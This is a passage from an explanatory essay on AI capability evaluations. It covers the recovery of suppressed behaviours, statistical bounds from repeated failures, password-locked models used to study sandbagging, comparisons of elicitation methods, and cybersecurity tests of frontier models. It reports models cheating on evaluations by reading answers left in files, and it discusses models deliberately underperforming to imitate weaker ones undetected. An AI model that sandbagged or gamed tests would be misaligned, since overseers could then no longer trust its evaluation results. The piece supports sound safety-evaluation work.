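Needing a lot of retraining to recover a behaviour does not prove that the behaviour was removed. During pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi periodically trained a model to become worse at predicting medical documents. To catch up later, it needed about 20 times as much medical text as a model trained on data that excluded those documents. The suppressed model had become harder to teach. Missing knowledge cannot explain the difference, because the filtered model lacked that knowledge too.

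### Whether suppression is enough

For many practical purposes, how hard it is to restore a behaviour matters more than whether the underlying mechanism remains in the model. If a fault stays rare through normal use and later training, users are protected from it even if traces remain in the weights. Suppressing a topic during pretraining can even make it harder to restore than if the model had never learned about it.

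This argument is strongest for models whose developers keep the weights private, because outsiders cannot freely retrain these models and the developers can monitor their use and correct safeguards that fail. Keeping some abilities may also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could let a filtered model look up sensitive information in a database for trusted users, without the model having memorised it.

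Whoever holds the weights, developers can train a model to suppress a fault only once they know about it, and He and colleagues' methods assume that someone has already identified the problem. Filtering similarly requires developers to recognise the relevant documents, so it suits a body of facts better than a tendency such as dishonesty, which a model could learn from almost any kind of text.

For models with public weights, suppressed behaviours have to stay hard to recover, even with methods that nobody has invented yet. If someone later finds an easier method, it will work on every copy already downloaded, and the developer cannot recall them. Attackers can also combine methods. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking stopped models from using harmful information in a prompt, but no defence they tested withstood a combination of attacks.

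## What capability evaluations can conclude

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Developers and governments use these evaluations to decide, for example, whether a model could break into a well-defended computer network and so needs stronger protections before release. They usually test a model after post-training, which can hide abilities as well as improve them. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the test did not bring it out.

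### Successes and failures as evidence

A success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. A model may still be able to do a task it failed, so an aligned model's score is a lower bound on its ability. The gap between the score and the true ceiling depends on how hard the evaluators tried to elicit more. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this a commonplace of AI evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether a model would solve more tasks with more engineering.

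Successes need checking too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. A model that reads the answer from a file left in the test system, for example, has not shown that it can solve the problem.

Repeated failure is stronger evidence of a low success rate when the model has made more attempts. If a model fails a task n times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because at any higher rate the chance of n failures would be less than 5%.

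| Failed attempts in a row | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model was the first to complete the attack, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a test with one attempt would have missed the ability 70% of the time, and a test with five attempts would have missed it 17% of the time.

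The token budget for each attempt also matters. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, every attempt would have failed, however many the evaluators made. AISI also estimated the length of the longest cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14.

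All these inferences are weaker if a model deliberately underperforms on evaluations, because a model that has information about what its evaluators can detect may be able to imitate a weaker model without being detected.

### Testing the methods on models with a hidden ability

To test whether a method can find a hidden ability, evaluators can hide one in a model and try to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. A model's score with the password is the most that a method could recover without it.

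The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. For the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a general knowledge test, recovery took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one group of problems also recovered performance on other groups, including some locked with a different password. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often recovered the hidden performance.

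A recovery curve can flatten well below a model's true ability. Training on a weaker model's answers left performance below the ceiling, however many answers the researchers used. On a task of explaining mistakes in programs, even training on correct reference explanations left a large gap. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that the model could not imitate those explanations well, since training on answers from a strong version of the same model closed the gap.

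Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built locked models that were meant to be harder to unlock. Some had only a password lock, while others also had circuit breaking, which altered their activations when the password was missing. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on these models in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*.

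Their own method looks for attention heads whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms, then trains a few parameters that adjust only those heads. The table shows each method's accuracy on locked versions of a base and an instruction-tuned Mistral model.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
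|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled phrase promising the correct answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise added to all weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

No method was best on all four models. Putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well as any other method on the password-locked models, but on the circuit-broken base model it scored less than half as high as prefilling a phrase. Fine-tuning the whole model did poorly on the password-locked models and well on the circuit-broken base model. An evaluator who relied on one method could easily have concluded that a hidden ability was absent. The comparison also omits accuracy with the password,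 so it does not show how close even the best method came to that upper limit.

Another experiment measured how many examples were needed to restore a model's performance. Qwen3-32B answered 27% of MMLU questions correctly when prompted to underperform. Fine-tuning the whole model on four demonstrations raised its average accuracy to 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across five runs. With 16 demonstrations, the average was 74% and the standard deviation 2 points. Training only selected heads on four demonstrations raised accuracy to 70%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Putting five examples in the prompt, without any training, raised it to 73%, but the same method lowered Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24% to 16%.

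The result required more data than the four demonstrations, because Niyigaba and colleagues used a separate set of 400 questions to choose the settings for every method. An evaluator with only four correct answers could not have done that.

### How closely locking resembles ordinary post-training

Some ordinary fine-tuning works rather like a password lock. In Yun and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for example, the chat template largely determined which behaviour appeared.

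Password-locking continues to train the ability it hides. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models on strong answers with the password and weak answers without it. Ordinary post-training often lasts much longer, and there is no reason for it to include examples of the behaviour it suppresses, so that behaviour may decay. Locked models are therefore probably an easy test for elicitation methods. A method that fails on them is too weak to support a claim that an ability is absent, and even one that succeeds may fail on an ordinary aligned model.

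Refusing a question may also differ internally from answering it badly. Niyigaba and colleagues told two models never to answer a question and measured each attention head's connections within its group as a share of all possible connections. The share fell by at most 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.31 to 1.66 when the prompt told the models to underperform. Their method uses this fall to choose which heads to adjust, so it may have little signal for choosing heads in a model that refuses. But refusal learned in training could look different from prompted refusal.

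These experiments also provide little evidence about diversity collapse. A method succeeds on a locked model if it restores correct answers, but this does not show that it could restore a base model's spread across equally acceptable answers.

### Current practice

Some evaluators remove refusals and other protections before testing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI models with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled. Zero Energy is a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. By the same 95% standard as before, 12 successes out of 12 put the true success rate above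 about 78%.

This result applies to a test network with no active defenders, where a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. AISI also states that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are weaker evidence of what it can do, since it might have succeeded with more attempts or a different setup. Disabling safeguards does not undo the rest of post-training, so even the tested versions may try a narrower range of approaches than they could.

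OpenAI treats ability and default behaviour separately in its documents. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

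Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it increased testing of the model's safeguards. This was a sensible response to the asymmetry because it did not wait for proof that the ability exists. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the model's release in September, states that Astra meets the threshold when it has the right tools and access. For default behaviour, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

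Outside evaluators also report results from repeated attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for some tests and reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once. On tests against real software and hardware, Astra succeeded on 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium ones and 39% of Hard ones. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any at the Elite level, but this does not set an upper limit on what either could do with more elicitation.

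AISI, working with Irregular, found that recent models can benefit from 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cybersecurity evaluations typically allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, gave models five attempts per task, with up to 30 million tokens per attempt on its main benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. Part of the analysis counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of the five attempts. This rule excludes lucky successes but also misses real abilities. A model that solves a task 20% of the time would meet the standard only 26% of the time, though it would succeed at least once in five attempts 67% of the time.

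Evaluators can also fine-tune a model before testing it. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that major developers planned to do this. In the same year, AISI recommended new tests whenever a developer gives users new ways to elicit abilities, such as access to fine-tuning. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the pretraining data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

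### An example of an evaluation report

Suppose evaluators want to know whether an aligned model can find security flaws in small programs. All the details and figures below are invented. Their report gives the following information:

- **Model:** a version that the developer trained without refusals.
- **Tasks:** 100 programs, each with one flaw. A checking program confirms whether the model's answer triggers it.
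- **Prompts:** the full text of a plain request, which the evaluators chose after trying four alternatives on other programs.
- **Samples:** 100 attempts per task at a temperature of 1, with no tokens discarded and a limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt.
- **Fine-tuning data:** up to 1,000 solutions by security engineers, all for kinds of flaws that do not appear in the test. The evaluators repeat the training five times at each size and report the average.
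- **Control:** a model of similar general ability whose pretraining data contained no security material.

Before any fine-tuning, the tested model solves 10 of the 100 tasks 80% of the time, solves 30 of them 5% of the time, and never solves the other 60. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 9.5%. With 10 attempts it solves 22% of the tasks at least once, and with 100 attempts it solves 40%.

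An evaluator who gave the model one attempt per program would conclude that it finds about one flaw in ten. With 100 attempts per program, the evaluator would conclude that it can find at least four in ten, though most of them only occasionally. For each unsolved program, 100 failures suggest a success rate below about 3% with this prompt, so someone who makes thousands of attempts might still solve some of these programs.

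The recovery curve shows what fine-tuning adds.

| Fine-tuning examples | Tested model, 1 attempt | Tested model, 100 attempts | Control, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 40% | 1% |
| 10 | 28% | 47% | 1% |
| 100 | 36% | 52% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 41% | 55% | 22% |

The first 100 examples raise the tested model's single-attempt score by 26.5 points and the control's by only 3, so most of this gain probably comes from ability the model already had. The next 900 examples add 5 points to the tested model's score and 18 to the control's. The evaluators can't count those last 5 points as hidden ability, because the same examples taught the control a great deal.

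Capability evaluations can show that, after training on 100 examples, the model finds at least 52% of the flaws within 100 attempts. The curve has begun to flatten, but that alone doesn't show that 55% is close to the ceiling, because Greenblatt and colleagues' curve for explaining program mistakes flattened well below a known ceiling.

### Tasks without an answer key

The checking program in this example almost never accepts a wrong answer, so one success is enough to show that the model can solve the problem. Open-ended tasks such as medical advice or fiction need a person or another model to judge the answers, and judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, a model that gives 100 bad answers has an 87% chance of at least one apparent success. More samples produce more false successes, so the score is no longer a reliable lower bound on capability.

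The user also has to find the good answer among the bad ones. When McFadyen and colleagues gave models no feedback, scoring the first or last submission instead of the best one lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a medical test that another model grades against criteria written by doctors. Models often reached a good answer on this test and then made it worse.

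HealthBench scores also rose by only 0.3 points on average when the token limit increased from 16,000 to 10 million. AISI suggests that extra compute helps little when a model can't check its own work. Alternatively, the answers may have improved in ways the grader could not detect. Mahran proves that an evaluator's conclusions can't depend on differences the evaluator doesn't perceive. If the grader is the limiting factor, eliciting more from the tested model will not raise the score, and the evaluators need a better grader.

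Variety is harder still to evaluate because it is a property of a set of answers. A judge can accept every story in a set of 100 without noticing that they all share one plot. Evaluators also need the base model for comparison, but the base versions of many commercial models are not public.

### Objections to heavy elicitation

One objection is that heavy elicitation overstates what users will get from a model. In the example, a user making one attempt with the released model would get at most the 9.5% result, and probably less because that model also refuses. Almost nobody uses a model with its safeguards disabled and a budget of millions of tokens.

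This is a good reason to report ordinary performance as well, but the higher score still matters. Attackers can steal weights, find ways around safeguards or keep trying. If each attempt to get around Astra's safeguards had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding a refusal, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, but the refusal rate for single requests is still a poor measure of how often a persistent user would succeed.

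The other objection is that elicitation may teach the model the ability it is supposed to reveal. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested.

Feedback can make this distinction harder to draw. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to each question. This raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct. Part of the larger gain may come from searching longer with knowledge the models already had, but each rejected answer also gave them information that an ordinary user often could not provide.

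Li and Liu argue that whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or creates it depends on the information in the training data, not on the name of the training method. This is why the invented report above includes a control.

This objection matters more to a researcher asking whether post-training hid or removed an ability than to a regulator. If training on a hundred examples makes a model with public weights dangerous, the regulator has reason to worry whether the ability was hidden or removed.
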